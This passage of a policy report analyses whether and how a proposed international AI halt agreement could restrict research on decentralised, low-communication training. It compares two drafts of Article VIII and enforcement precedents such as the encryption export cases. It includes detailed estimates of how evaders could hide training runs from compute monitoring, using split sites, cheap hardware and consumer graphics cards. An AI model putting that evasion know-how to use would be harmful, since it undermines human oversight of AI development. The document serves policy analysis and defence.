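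Kryś and colleagues also expect large companies to keep their lead. These companies can quickly adopt any method that proves useful, and they can afford the fast memory that often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Distributed training would even strengthen their position by helping them get around power shortages. Kryś and colleagues recommend that governments deciding whether to intervene look at the marginal risk, meaning the danger that decentralised training adds beyond what people can already do by other means. They think intervention may be unnecessary if decentralised models stay far behind the frontier and society can develop defences.

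A halt would change the result of that test. While companies are free to train, a secret network's model would be worse than those anyone can rent, but during a halt it might be the best new model in the world. Scher and colleagues also doubt that defences would be enough. Some attacks, possibly including biological ones, may remain much cheaper than protection against them, and attackers may have the advantage for a while even where defence eventually wins.

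A fully decentralised network would also be harder to shut down. Kryś and colleagues note that running an openly released model at scale still takes expensive, specialised computers, usually in large clusters, where the authorities can intervene. A network with no central coordination might have no place where they could do so.

### Objections to limiting computing power at all

Restricting research to protect limits on computing power is pointless if the limits themselves are a mistake. Dean Ball, an American policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (2024) that any fixed limit becomes outdated in one of two ways. Computing gets cheaper, so the limit covers more small developers until the government has to raise it. But developers also learn to use computing more efficiently, so a higher limit misses small models that can do what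 only large ones could before. Ball's example was GPT-4, which some models with 8 billion parameters matched on important tests within 18 months.

Ball also thought evaders could learn from such limits how to avoid them, since a developer could work out from a rule that makes cloud providers identify only their largest customers how small to make each piece of a run. In 2024 he wasn't sure that training could span different owners or different types of chip. Covenant AI, Pluralis and Google have since shown that it can, at least below frontier scale.

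Scher and colleagues agree that better algorithms would undermine a fixed limit, but their response is to propose restricting the research. Ball concludes that governments should build institutions to cope with AI rather than pretend to control it. Ball expects prohibition to produce something like the war on drugs and drive development "into the dark".

Rahman's simulator is an example of what governments could lose if that happened. Rahman originally assumed that replicas could compress their updates 16-fold, then raised the figure to 150-fold after Covenant AI published its results. If Covenant AI had kept them secret, regulators would still be using a figure almost ten times too low. The draft agreement could avoid some of this damage by monitoring certain research instead of banning it, although people who expect a ban have a reason to stop talking to the monitors.

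Ball also observed that nearly everyone in AI research benefits from distributed training. Chinese developers have an extra reason to want it, because American export controls limit the chips they can get. A restriction would therefore have many opponents, including some governments.

Milton Mueller, who studies internet policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, rejects the idea of governing AI as a single technology. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) describes AI as an outgrowth of ordinary computing that depends on data, devices, networks and software. He argues that controlling AI would mean controlling all four, which would seriously harm free expression, competition and innovation, and that the power this required could backfire on the people who asked for it. *It's Just Distributed Computing*, also by Mueller, says that governing AI means "total control of distributed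 computing" and proposes regulating particular applications instead. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and thinks supporters of compute governance have to answer it.

The usual answer is that frontier training needs very unusual computing hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, from the British research institute GovAI, says that advanced models take tens of thousands of specialised chips, which nobody can buy or use without attracting attention. A government can control those chips without controlling every laptop. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives a less confident assessment, because chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium or enriched uranium but are not equivalent to them.

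GovAI's answer works for tens of thousands of chips but much less well for 16. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade. That would make Mueller's objection much harder to dismiss.

Regulating applications also has a weakness if the main danger is that someone creates a catastrophically dangerous model at all. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once it exists, its owner can copy it like any other file, and other countries have no way to verify that every copy is gone. Mueller's proposal makes sense for harms that governments can deal with after a model is in use, such as discrimination or fraud, but it offers little to someone who expects the first serious failure to be irreversible.

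### What decentralised training could offer

Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage over ordinary training where data is private. Conversations, car sensor readings and security-camera footage contain far more information than the public internet, but their owners hesitate to hand them to AI companies. Decentralised training can use such data without moving it to a central organisation or across a border. The resulting models could be more personal, suit local conditions better and make it easier for countries to work together. Keeping the data in place doesn't fully protect it, because models sometimes reproduce their training data.

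Access to computing is the other main benefit. Hyperdimensional reports that most universities have at best a few hundred AI chips for all their researchers, and combining universities' chips would allow much larger experiments. Big companies would benefit too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects companies to build multi-gigawatt data centres first. Those sites would be easy to find, so a ban that covered this work would give up its benefits without making evasion any harder.

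Kryś and colleagues also mention the argument that people and countries will lose economic and political power unless capable AI is spread widely, which cheap, collectively owned models might achieve. Scher and colleagues reply that the race to superintelligence threatens the balance of power much more, because winning it could give unrivalled power to perhaps one to ten people. They accept that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but think the present course creates more.

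That reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon unless there is a halt. If it isn't, the draft would give two governments authority over who may train large models, in return for protection against a distant danger.

Nobody can fully separate the useful research from the dangerous research, since DiLoCo grew out of a method meant to keep phone users' data private. A ban on new methods would at least leave existing ones available. Universities could still combine registered chips for permitted training runs if the draft's list of approved techniques included those methods. The ban would deny future improvements to universities as well as to evaders.

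### What a ban could still protect

DiLoCo, SparseLoCo and the code behind Covenant-72B are already public and no government can withdraw them, so a ban could protect only against improvements that nobody has made yet. Rahman's simulation gives an upper limit on how large some of those improvements could be.

Suppose that perfect methods raised both of Rahman's efficiency factors to 1: η, for splitting the work, and χ, for training too small a model. The quality-adjusted compute would then grow by a factor of 1/(η × χ). For Rahman's network at 10^25 FLOP this is

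1 / (0.37 × 0.625) ≈ 4.3.

This figure and those in the last two columns of the table follow from the simulation's results by simple arithmetic, but Rahman doesn't give them. The final column shows how long algorithms in general would take to provide the same gain if they improved threefold a year.

| Target (local-equivalent FLOP) | η | χ | Largest possible gain | Equivalent general progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
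| 10^24 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 times | 3 months |
| 10^25 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 times | 16 months |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 times | 33 months |
| 10^26 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 times | 27 months |

Restricting the research would protect almost nothing at 10^24 FLOP, where the draft's ban would begin, because an evader with two sites already loses very little by splitting a training run between them. At 10^25 FLOP, a perfect method for splitting runs would help an evader, but it would not greatly change what they could do.

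The estimated 12-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP is too low. It is based on the chips performing the same number of operations as before, but perfect methods would also keep them busier. At 40% of their peak speed instead of 2.7%, they would perform about 15 times as many operations, making the total gain around 180-fold. 124 sites with about $100 million worth of hardware could then match 10^26 FLOP in a single data centre. Rahman's $3.8 billion network delivers only about a fifth of that.

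Real methods will never be perfect, and a single improvement would help much less than a perfect method. Compressing updates ten times more, for example, would help about as much as making the connection ten times faster. Rahman estimates that raising connection speed from 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second would reduce the hardware cost of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $13 million. Researchers may already have achieved some of the possible gain, because methods published in 2026 seem to lose less to drift than the simulator assumes.

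Research on algorithms in general has no such known limit. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the evader at 10^25 FLOP would gain as much in 16 months as it would from perfect distributed training. Barnett cites estimates of up to 60-fold a year, which would shorten this to about four months. Restricting research on distributed training would therefore achieve very little while other algorithms research continued, so it makes sense only as part of a wider restriction.

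Developers dispute that the remaining problems are fundamental. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* claims there is "no core technical blocker", though the company needs investors and users to believe this. The post also says that decentralised training is possible today only "in certain configurations", and describes several research directions towards a more general system. A ban could still slow that research and the engineering that would make large networks reliable.

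### Why consumer hardware could matter more

Better communication can recover only what an evader loses by splitting a training run, but better use of consumer hardware would give the evader more chips, with no similar limit. It would also undermine the measures that Rahman and Barnett prefer, because a registry of AI chips doesn't include the graphics cards in people's homes.

Folding@home had 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. If that many people each contributed a machine like those in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, the network would have the nominal speed of about 105,000 H100s. That is more than the 75,296 chips in Rahman's largest network, and each machine would be far too small to register. At the 24% utilisation that Pluralis achieved, the network could perform around 2 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Drift and compression would make the resulting model worse than that many operations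 would normally produce.

A secret developer couldn't openly recruit 280,000 volunteers. But an open project might not try to hide, and a secret one could buy gaming cards without drawing the attention that an order for hundreds of H100s would.

Memory is currently the main obstacle, because developers have to split a large model between many cards that exchange data constantly. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) tries to get around this by dividing training into local tasks that suit consumer machines, and presents the approach as a direct attack on the bottleneck that makes AI development governable. If it worked, networks of small participants could train capable models without a data centre, but it has not yet been shown to work at large scale.

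The draft agreement doesn't prioritise research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Scher and colleagues mention it as something the treaty's technical body might restrict later if it threatened verification. Based on the arithmetic, it may be worth monitoring from the beginning. It would also be the hardest part to restrict fairly, because better graphics cards and laptops have many other uses, and restricting the research would come close to the control of all computing that Mueller warns about.

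### When each option is the better one

A government that doesn't intend to limit AI training has no reason to restrict this research. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 don't require anyone to register a cluster, so a developer wouldn't need to split up a training run to hide it from regulators. Such a government would do better to regulate applications and improve its reporting rules.

Hardware rules and detection are a better choice than restricting research when the limit is near the frontier, because an evader would need tens of thousands of chips and few organisations can buy that many. They are also better for a short halt. Barnett thinks research restrictions would probably become necessary only if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. If the limit is as low as 10^24 FLOP, it is too late for a research ban to stop distributed runs of that size, however long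 the halt lasts, and only finding the chips would help.

Restricting research on distributed training becomes worthwhile in a long halt, when other algorithms research is also restricted and most large stocks of chips are under control. Methods would then improve slowly enough for a fourfold gain to matter, and covering one more subject would add only a modest burden. The best candidates for restriction would be methods that let very large networks or consumer machines train big models, because those could add far more than another improvement to DiLoCo.

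Restricting the research would hinder private evaders, who depend on published work, more than it would hinder a state with its own secret laboratory. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that limits on human researchers would lose much of their effect once AI systems could do the research themselves. A government that expected either to happen soon would have to rely mainly on controlling chips.

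Before any halt is agreed, monitoring the research seems better than banning it. Monitoring would show regulators what evaders could do, let scientists continue useful work, and avoid the free-speech problems of a ban. The drawback is that every new method scientists publish will still be available if a halt comes.

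## Defining which research is restricted

A government has to define research on distributed training before monitoring or banning it. People at MIRI have published two definitions, each in an Article VIII on "restricted research". One is in the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The other is in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues.

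Neither is a finished law. The introduction to the book's treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, calls it an illustrative example by people who are not policymakers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance but leaves open which research they should restrict. As of early November 2026, MIRI listed no publication that settles this question. Defining the restricted research may be harder than setting a limit on computing power. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) saw no technical obstacle to defining thresholds for computing power, but thought defining and prohibiting dangerous algorithms research would take significant effort.

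### The two versions of Article VIII

*Article VIII* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much broader than Scher and colleagues' version. It restricts all "distributed or decentralized training methods", and also "training methods optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Scher and colleagues restrict distributed and decentralised methods only if they "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). They also restrict training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV", which limits training runs.

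The book's version of the rest of the article is also broader. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI development more efficient, whereas Scher and colleagues restrict an improvement only if it would dramatically reduce the computing needed or be a significant step towards superintelligence. The book also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. Scher and colleagues restrict such research only if it would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and they exempt work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis and climate modelling.

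The full text of the agreement still had the same clause on distributed training in May 2026. The conference version by Scher and colleagues, published on 15 July 2026, leaves out the articles and refers readers to the full paper, so it doesn't change the clause. MIRI's summary from May 2026 lists distributed and decentralised training among the restricted subjects but omits the condition about superintelligence, so someone who read only the summary would think the rule was about as broad as the book's.

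### What each version catches and misses

The book's wording is easier to apply because an official doesn't have to predict what a method will lead to. Its main problem is the word "distributed", which in engineers' older sense would make the clause cover almost all research on training large models. A drafter would have to specify that the chips are at separate sites and how far apart those sites must be.

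The narrower wording spares a lot of useful work, but it has four gaps.

The standard of enabling superintelligence is too high to cover the threat. Rahman's simulated $3.8 billion network would deliver less quality-adjusted compute than Meta used for Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, and nobody thinks that model is superintelligent. A developer could argue that a method for secretly training at 10^25 FLOP, ten times the threshold for the agreement's ban, falls outside the clause. An official would struggle to prove otherwise because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how much training would make a model particularly dangerous.

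The part about evading thresholds refers to Article IV, but it should refer to Article V or to both. Article IV limits the total FLOP in a run, and low-communication training doesn't reduce that total. It helps a developer avoid the registration rule in Article V. A sympathetic court might decide that exceeding the Article IV limit undetected counts as evading it, but the drafters could name both articles.

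The clause also omits monitored facilities. Article VII would let inspectors slow the connections between registered chips so that they can run existing models but can't train new ones. Scher and colleagues say this works because training in 2025 needed much more bandwidth than running a model. Better low-communication training methods would weaken this safeguard.

The last gap is consumer hardware. Scher and colleagues dropped the book's clause on it. Their commentary suggests a later restriction on research into the hardware itself, but that would miss software that makes better use of existing gaming cards.

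The article's opening sentence might close some of these gaps. It covers research that would "undermine verification of compliance", and its list of examples begins with "includes", so officials could probably restrict methods that are not listed. The book's list appears to be exhaustive, so the article's version, though narrower, gives officials more discretion here and researchers less warning about what is restricted. A better clause would cover methods that let someone exceed the training limits without being detected, wherever the chips are.

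### Controlled and banned research

Both versions divide restricted research into two categories, controlled and banned. Scientists may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and make it available for international review. Governments may not conduct banned research themselves and must prevent anyone else in their territory from doing so.

A Research Controls division with a representative from every member state decides which category applies, but neither version gives it a test for doing so. A researcher might know that a new training method falls under Article VIII and still not know whether they would have to file paperwork or face prosecution. For most scientists, this would matter more than exactly where restricted research begins.

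The division also answers questions about the boundaries and can move them when conditions change or when a researcher, organisation or government asks. According to MIRI, the Coalition Technical Body could update most definitions unless the Executive Council vetoed the change, while fundamental changes would need a formal amendment accepted by every Council member. Individual Council members could veto the body's decisions, so the United States or China could probably block a ban on a method it wanted to keep using. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change key thresholds for up to 30 days before needing the Council's approval. MIRI mentions this power only for thresholds, but it would be at least as useful for restricting a dangerous new training method, which could spread round the world in a day.

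The rules on sharing are stricter than the rules on controlled research. Both versions forbid member states from assisting, encouraging or sharing banned research, including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, supplying controlled tools or chips, or facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues made the list long because a project can span several countries. In their example, a company in one country hires someone in a second who operates chips in a third, and each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping its part.

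Taken literally, this paragraph binds governments rather than individuals. A state university's course on a banned method would probably violate it. It is less clear whether a private lecturer's course would, although the commentary suggests that the drafters want governments to prevent those courses too.

Neither version has a cut-off date. The clause on algorithms in general covers "improvements", which implies something new, but the clause on distributed training covers "methods", which could include existing ones. If the division banned the whole category, a lecturer who explained DiLoCo from the 2023 paper might be sharing banned research, even though anyone can download the paper. A drafter should limit the ban to methods first made public after a fixed date.

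### How the two versions apply to particular cases

The verdicts in this table are an interpretation of the two texts. Neither MIRI nor any government has endorsed these verdicts. "Restricted" means the research would be at least controlled, and possibly banned.

| Case | Book's version | Version by Scher and colleagues | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new optimiser similar to DiLoCo | Restricted | Probably restricted | It helps distant sites train together, but nobody can show that it would enable superintelligence |
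| Training across two declared data centres | Restricted if it involves developing a new method | Not restricted if the method needs very fast connections | Inspectors already monitor both sites |
| Federated learning among hospitals | Restricted | Not restricted | Only the narrower version exempts medical applications |
| Gradient compression inside one data centre | Probably restricted | Unclear | The same technique could work between hidden sites |
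| Fine-tuning on a gaming card | Restricted if it involves developing a new method | Not restricted | One card is far too slow to approach the limits |
| A protocol that pays volunteers to train a model | Restricted | Probably restricted | It recruits machines that nobody has registered |
| Fault-tolerance software | Restricted if designed for distributed training | Unclear | It is as useful in a large data centre as in an unreliable network |
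| A simulator that helps regulators estimate evasion | Not restricted | Probably not restricted | It isn't a training method, though its results could help an evader |

The answers for the two data centres and the gaming card depend on whether someone is doing research or only using its results. A company that uses existing software to train a model across two sites isn't doing research, so Article VIII doesn't apply. The agreement's limits on training runs still apply, however many sites the company uses.

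The gaming card is the easiest case to settle with numbers. A machine like those in the middle stages of Pluralis-8B, running at 40% of its nominal 370 trillion operations per second, would need

10^22 / (3.7 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 6.8 × 10^7 seconds,

or more than two years, to reach the level at which monitoring starts. It would take 21 years to reach the limit on post-training. The book's version would nevertheless restrict a student's new technique for fine-tuning a small model at home, because the technique suits consumer hardware. The student's own work is harmless, but the same technique could be valuable to a network of 100,000 such cards.

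It is hard to separate an application from a method. Hospitals can use federated learning to train a diagnostic model together, for example, with each hospital training on its own patients' records and sharing only changes to the model. Scher and colleagues' exemption covers this research if it focuses on diagnosis and doesn't advance general abilities. But a much better way to combine the hospitals' updates might also work for language models, as an earlier federated method did in DiLoCo. The exemption would then cover the diagnostic tool more clearly than the paper describing the method.

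The inventor of an optimiser like DiLoCo could also truthfully present it as an improvement to training in one place, because DiLoCo helps slightly even with a single replica. The optimiser would then avoid the clause on distributed training and, unless the improvement was dramatic, Scher and colleagues' clause on algorithms.

A payment protocol that only transfers money isn't a training method under either version, but one that also checks participants' updates, like Covenant AI's, is part of the training method. A drafter who wanted to restrict the second kind without affecting every online payment system would have to state this distinction explicitly.

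Reasonable officials would be most likely to disagree about fault tolerance. The same software is useful both to Google, whose enormous data centres inspectors can easily find, and to an evader with old chips and poor connections. Because the software has a large lawful use, controlled status seems more reasonable than a ban.

### Defining the research by method

A drafter who found both versions unsatisfactory could define the research by its method, a measurable property, the size of the experiments or its purpose.

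A list of methods is the most predictable option. It could cover any technique in which replicas take several training steps between exchanges, or in which separately owned machines each hold part of a model. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent from biology, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed not to carry out certain especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, but did not try to stop genetics research as a whole.

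A list of restricted techniques can cover only what people have already invented. A researcher can avoid it by combining permitted techniques or by changing a listed one until it no longer fits the description, and officials can add a new method only after someone discloses it. A detailed list would also show evaders which techniques the authorities consider effective. If the drafters use broad categories instead, the list would cover work by hospitals, universities, and companies that want more reliable data centres.

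### Defining it by a measurable property

The obvious property is the amount of communication a method needs for a given amount of computing. In ordinary data parallelism, a replica sends 2 bytes per parameter at each step and performs about 6 operations per parameter for every token. If it processes B tokens per step, exchanges data only every H steps and compresses its updates c-fold, then

bytes sent per operation = 2N / (6 × N × B × H × c) = 1 / (3 × B × H × c).

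The number of parameters, N, cancels out, so one limit could apply to models of any size. The table assumes a million tokens per step. Its last column gives the upload speed a node of 16 H100s would need to compute without pausing, if it computes at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

| Arrangement | Bytes sent per billion operations | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, no compression | 333 | 42 gigabits per second |
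| Exchange every 500 steps, no compression | 0.67 | 84 megabits per second |
| Exchange every 20 steps, compressed 150 times | 0.11 | 14 megabits per second |

A threshold of one byte per billion operations would clearly separate ordinary training from the low-communication methods, but a researcher could exceed it without changing the algorithm. With 100,000 tokens per step instead of a million, the arrangement in the middle row would send 6.7 bytes per billion operations and fall outside the rule.

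The ratio is even less suitable for consumer hardware. A typical machine in Pluralis's middle stages, doing useful work at 24% of its nominal speed and using all of a 200-megabit connection, would exchange about 280 bytes per billion operations. That is close to the figure for ordinary training in a data centre, because a slow chip does little computing for each byte it exchanges. A rule based on this ratio could therefore miss the networks of gaming cards that would be hardest for a chip registry to find.

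An absolute limit on connection speed would work better. For example, a rule could cover any method that trains a model nearly as well as ordinary training when no site has a connection faster than 1 gigabit per second. This rule would cover the methods behind Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. It would exclude training between large data centres that depends on private optical fibre, and probably many uses of streaming DiLoCo, which needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second in simulations to keep its chips busy.

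The rule would also need to define "nearly as well" with a number, and whether a method met that threshold could depend on the size of the model tested. With eight replicas, DiLoCo's penalty was 3.9% in Charles and colleagues' smallest model but 1.1% in one with 2.4 billion parameters. A rule covering methods with a penalty below 2% would therefore apply to DiLoCo only if regulators relied on the larger model's result. Regulators would have to specify the model sizes or run the tests themselves.

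This option would do the most harm to lawful research for people with slow connections, including hospitals, phone users and universities that want to pool their chips. But researchers would know whether their work was restricted, and monitoring software could apply a measurable rule more easily. Scher points out that software could enforce a ban on all new training by distinguishing training from the use of existing models, but that most realistic definitions of restricted research would be much harder to enforce this way.

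### Defining it by the scale of experiments

Restricting only large experiments would not affect most academics, and regulators could measure experiments in the same units as training limits. But the restriction would not cover most of the work that produces new methods.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s, or of the computing used to train GPT-2 (2019), would still have allowed half of them. Eight H100s is half the number that the draft agreement would leave unregistered, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

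Research on distributed training can be just as small. The largest model in Charles and colleagues' main set of experiments has 2.4 billion parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 7 × 10^20 FLOP. An unregistered node of 16 H100s could do that in about 12 hours. Researchers can also study large numbers of replicas with little compute by using tiny models, as *SPICE* did with 128 replicas.

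However, Scher reports that many ideas that work well at a small scale fail at a larger one, and that the benefit of several important innovations depends on how much computing a developer uses. This matters here because the main uncertainty about Rahman's larger networks is how thousands of replicas behave. A limit on the scale of experiments would let people invent methods but make it harder to find out which ones work.

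The draft agreement already contains such a limit in practice. Because supervised runs may use only approved techniques, nobody could lawfully test an unapproved method above 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues add that a new technique in a supervised run would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research. Article VIII therefore matters mainly for theory and for experiments below 10^22 FLOP, and a version that covered only large experiments would add almost nothing.

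People could get around a scale limit by running many small experiments and extrapolating from the results, as Charles and colleagues did to choose the settings for their largest models. The limit would mostly burden researchers who want to check whether a lawful technique still works in a large system.

### Defining it by purpose or effect

A purpose test would restrict research done in order to evade the rules. It would burden lawful research least but catch very little, because the companies and academics who develop these methods have ordinary reasons for doing so. An evader could use their published results without contacting them, and a researcher who did intend evasion could claim one of the same reasons.

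Such a test could also be unfair. Two teams might publish the same algorithm, one to make data centres more reliable and the other because it believes no government should control AI. Officials might treat the second team's political opinions as proof of its purpose.

Scher and colleagues' main clause covers methods that "would enable" superintelligence outside monitored facilities, whatever their purpose. Regulators would not have to judge researchers' motives, but they would have to predict what the research will lead to. Scher acknowledges that this is inherently difficult, and discusses requiring high-risk organisations and researchers to register their plans in advance. Registration would still make a vague rule fairer, because the authorities would be at fault if they approved a plan that turned out to be dangerous, and anyone who avoided registering would find it hard to claim ignorance.

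A combination would probably work better than any of these alone. Regulators could use the limit on connection speed to decide which methods are controlled, since it is fairly clear and a researcher whose work was wrongly classified would face only some monitoring. They could then use a short list to decide which methods are banned, starting with those that let very large networks or consumer machines train big models. Most work on fault tolerance would be free or controlled under such a rule, and the hospitals would need an exemption.

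### Exemptions and the risk of leaks

Scher and colleagues' exemption for specific applications protects the hospitals, but neither version of Article VIII expressly exempts research on verification. The Coalition Technical Body would lead work on better ways to monitor chips, with member states' support. That provision covers official work but doesn't clearly cover an independent researcher who wants to show that the official methods fail.

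Rahman's simulator exposed a weakness in the draft agreement, but it also calculates the cheapest hardware for an evader. Scher acknowledges that work on verification could also guide evaders, though he thinks his own paper adds very little to that risk. An exemption could allow anyone to estimate what known methods can do, so that only developing new ones would require a licence.

Regulators would sometimes need the new methods too. They couldn't judge how dangerous a network of 34 sites would be if every experiment stopped at 16 replicas. A licensed team could test a larger network inside a declared data centre by artificially slowing the connections, and inspectors could watch the whole experiment. Researchers already simulate slow connections and hardware failures this way, so nobody would have to build a real network of small sites.

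MIRI says that the technical body could authorise specialised runs as exceptions to the training limits, for example for narrow safety or medical purposes. Permission for a large run wouldn't automatically include permission to invent a new way of distributing it, so a developer might need both.

The phrase "outside of monitored facilities" refers to where people could use a method, not where they invented it. A team in a fully monitored data centre that discovered how to train over home internet connections would still be doing restricted research. In the next article, both versions of the treaty provide for accidental discoveries, and *Article IX* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires each government to set up a secure system for reporting and containing them.

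These methods would be difficult to contain. A stolen copy of Llama 3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes, but the formulas for DiLoCo fit on a few lines, so a researcher can remember them and use them in a new job without copying a file. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure. Monitoring the chips in a licensed facility would show what its staff ran there, but would not detect the knowledge they took with them when they left.

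Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would spread licensed methods further. Governments would have to make controlled research available to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. The technical body would also have to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. An American laboratory's licensed method for training over slow connections would therefore reach the Chinese government, and a Chinese laboratory's would reach the American government. These two states are also the most able to run a secret programme. If a member later left the agreement, the others could ask it to give up its chips during the 12-month notice period, but its officials would still know the methods.

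The drafters could reduce this risk by letting reviewers see a method only at the laboratory that developed it and by sending other governments only the measured results, such as how many sites the method can use and how fast their connections must be. That would conflict with the present rule on sharing everything with the United States and China. Each country would then have to trust reviewers' conclusions about the other's most sensitive research. For methods that would be very valuable to an evader, it may be safer to grant no licence and accept a less accurate estimate of the threat.

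## Enforcing the restriction on researchers, publications and code

The main low-communication methods are already public, so enforcement would have to focus on research not yet published and on the people who could do it. MIRI's draft agreement leaves the details of domestic law largely to each government. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Most of their precedents for harsher measures are American, and some led to court cases.

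### Withdrawing public money

The mildest option is to stop paying for the research. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which make a virus more infectious or more harmful to study how it might evolve. People sometimes wrongly call this a pause on the research itself, as Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the proposed treaty. A laboratory with private money could legally have continued, although scientists were also developing norms against the work. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest grant proposals.

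Virologists need secure laboratories and often depend on public grants, so losing a grant can stop a project. Companies do much of the research on distributed training, so it depends much less on governments. The experiments can also be very cheap. Sixteen H100s could train the largest model in Charles and colleagues' main set of experiments in about 12 hours, which would cost around $600 if each chip rents for $3 an hour.

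A funding pause would mainly affect university groups, which are also the most likely to publish their results and talk to regulators. It would be easy to introduce and reverse but would leave most of the field untouched.

### Conditions at journals and code hosts

Conferences and journals could refuse papers on restricted methods, or publish the results without the details. Websites that host code could remove the software or share it only with approved users. These organisations could do this voluntarily without violating the US First Amendment, which protects free speech only against government restriction. Constitutional problems would arise if officials ordered a journal to refuse a paper.

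The best-known precedent for voluntary restraint is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on limits to recombinant DNA research. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. Scientists had therefore accepted the main restrictions before the government enforced them.

Researchers in distributed training are also a fairly small community who read one another's papers, and their conferences could agree on similar guidelines. But the biologists were worried about their own experiments and wanted to continue them safely, whereas many people who work on distributed training see wider access to AI as its purpose, and some have built companies around it. Guidelines on laboratory safety would also not address the danger from distributed training, which comes from publishing the method. A biologist could contain a dangerous organism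 in a secure laboratory and still publish what the experiment showed. An experiment with eight small replicas harms nobody, but the published method could help someone evade the restriction.

Removing code would achieve little for a method as simple as DiLoCo, because a competent programmer could write a new version from the paper. Removal would matter more for software that keeps hundreds of unreliable machines working together, because somebody has to maintain it. But copies would still survive, as Covenant AI's code reportedly did when the company left Bittensor.

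### Export control and the cryptography cases

Under American export law, telling a foreigner about a controlled technology can count as exporting it, even if both people are in the same office in California. Scher and colleagues explain that this "deemed export" requires a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A government could add low-communication training to the list of controlled technologies.

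The rules generally exempt published information, so they would not cover DiLoCo or SparseLoCo and would mainly cover unpublished work inside companies. A start-up might need a licence before a foreign engineer could see its training software. This could seriously disrupt a field where teams often span several countries.

Export control is also a poor fit for the treaty because it depends on nationality. An American who explains a new method to another American does not export it, though either could use it to evade the agreement. And it would make little sense to bar a Chinese engineer in California from seeing a method that officials had already sent to Beijing under the draft's sharing rules.

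The United States has tried to control an area of computer science this way before. Until 1996 it used its arms-export rules to limit the spread of encryption, which it classed as a "defense article". Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper with human-readable source code. He would have had to register as an arms dealer and obtain a licence to put the code online, so he sued in 1995. The State Department then said that its rules restricted the source code and the instructions but not the paper, according to the later appeal judgment.

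Bernstein won in the district court. *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, an article from Middle Tennessee State University, quotes the judge's finding that the rules restrained "the most common expressive activities of scholars", such as teaching a class or speaking at a conference. The draft agreement's rule against sharing banned research also covers teaching and publishing.

Three appeal judges, Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999), then decided by two to one that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before anyone has heard or read it. The majority objected that scientists needed a licence before publishing, officials had unlimited discretion to refuse one, and there were too few procedural safeguards. Nelson, dissenting in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, argued that exporting source code is not an expressive activity,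 even if people may sometimes use code to express ideas. The court did not treat all software as expression, according to a summary from Columbia University, Global Freedom of Expression's *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999).

The ruling ceased to be a precedent in September 1999, when the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel and withdrew the earlier opinion (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The government loosened its rules, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. In 2000, another appeals court decided that the First Amendment protects source code, but the Supreme Court never settled how far officials could restrict it. Scher considers the constitutional position still ambiguous.

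Government controls on encryption are probably the closest precedent for restricting distributed training research. They covered algorithms that academics wanted to publish, which had valuable lawful uses but were also of some use to an adversary. The government eventually gave up most of the controls, partly because businesses needed encryption for online trade. Distributed training does not yet have a comparable group of ordinary users, so commercial pressure against a restriction might be weaker.

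The appeal judges' objections also apply directly to the draft agreement, which lets officials decide where controlled research ends and banned research begins. An American law based on it would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it defined the restricted research narrowly, set a deadline for licensing decisions and allowed a quick appeal to a judge. Ratifying the agreement as a treaty wouldn't avoid the problem, because a treaty doesn't override the First Amendment. If a court struck down the publication ban, the United States could be unable to do what it had promised China.

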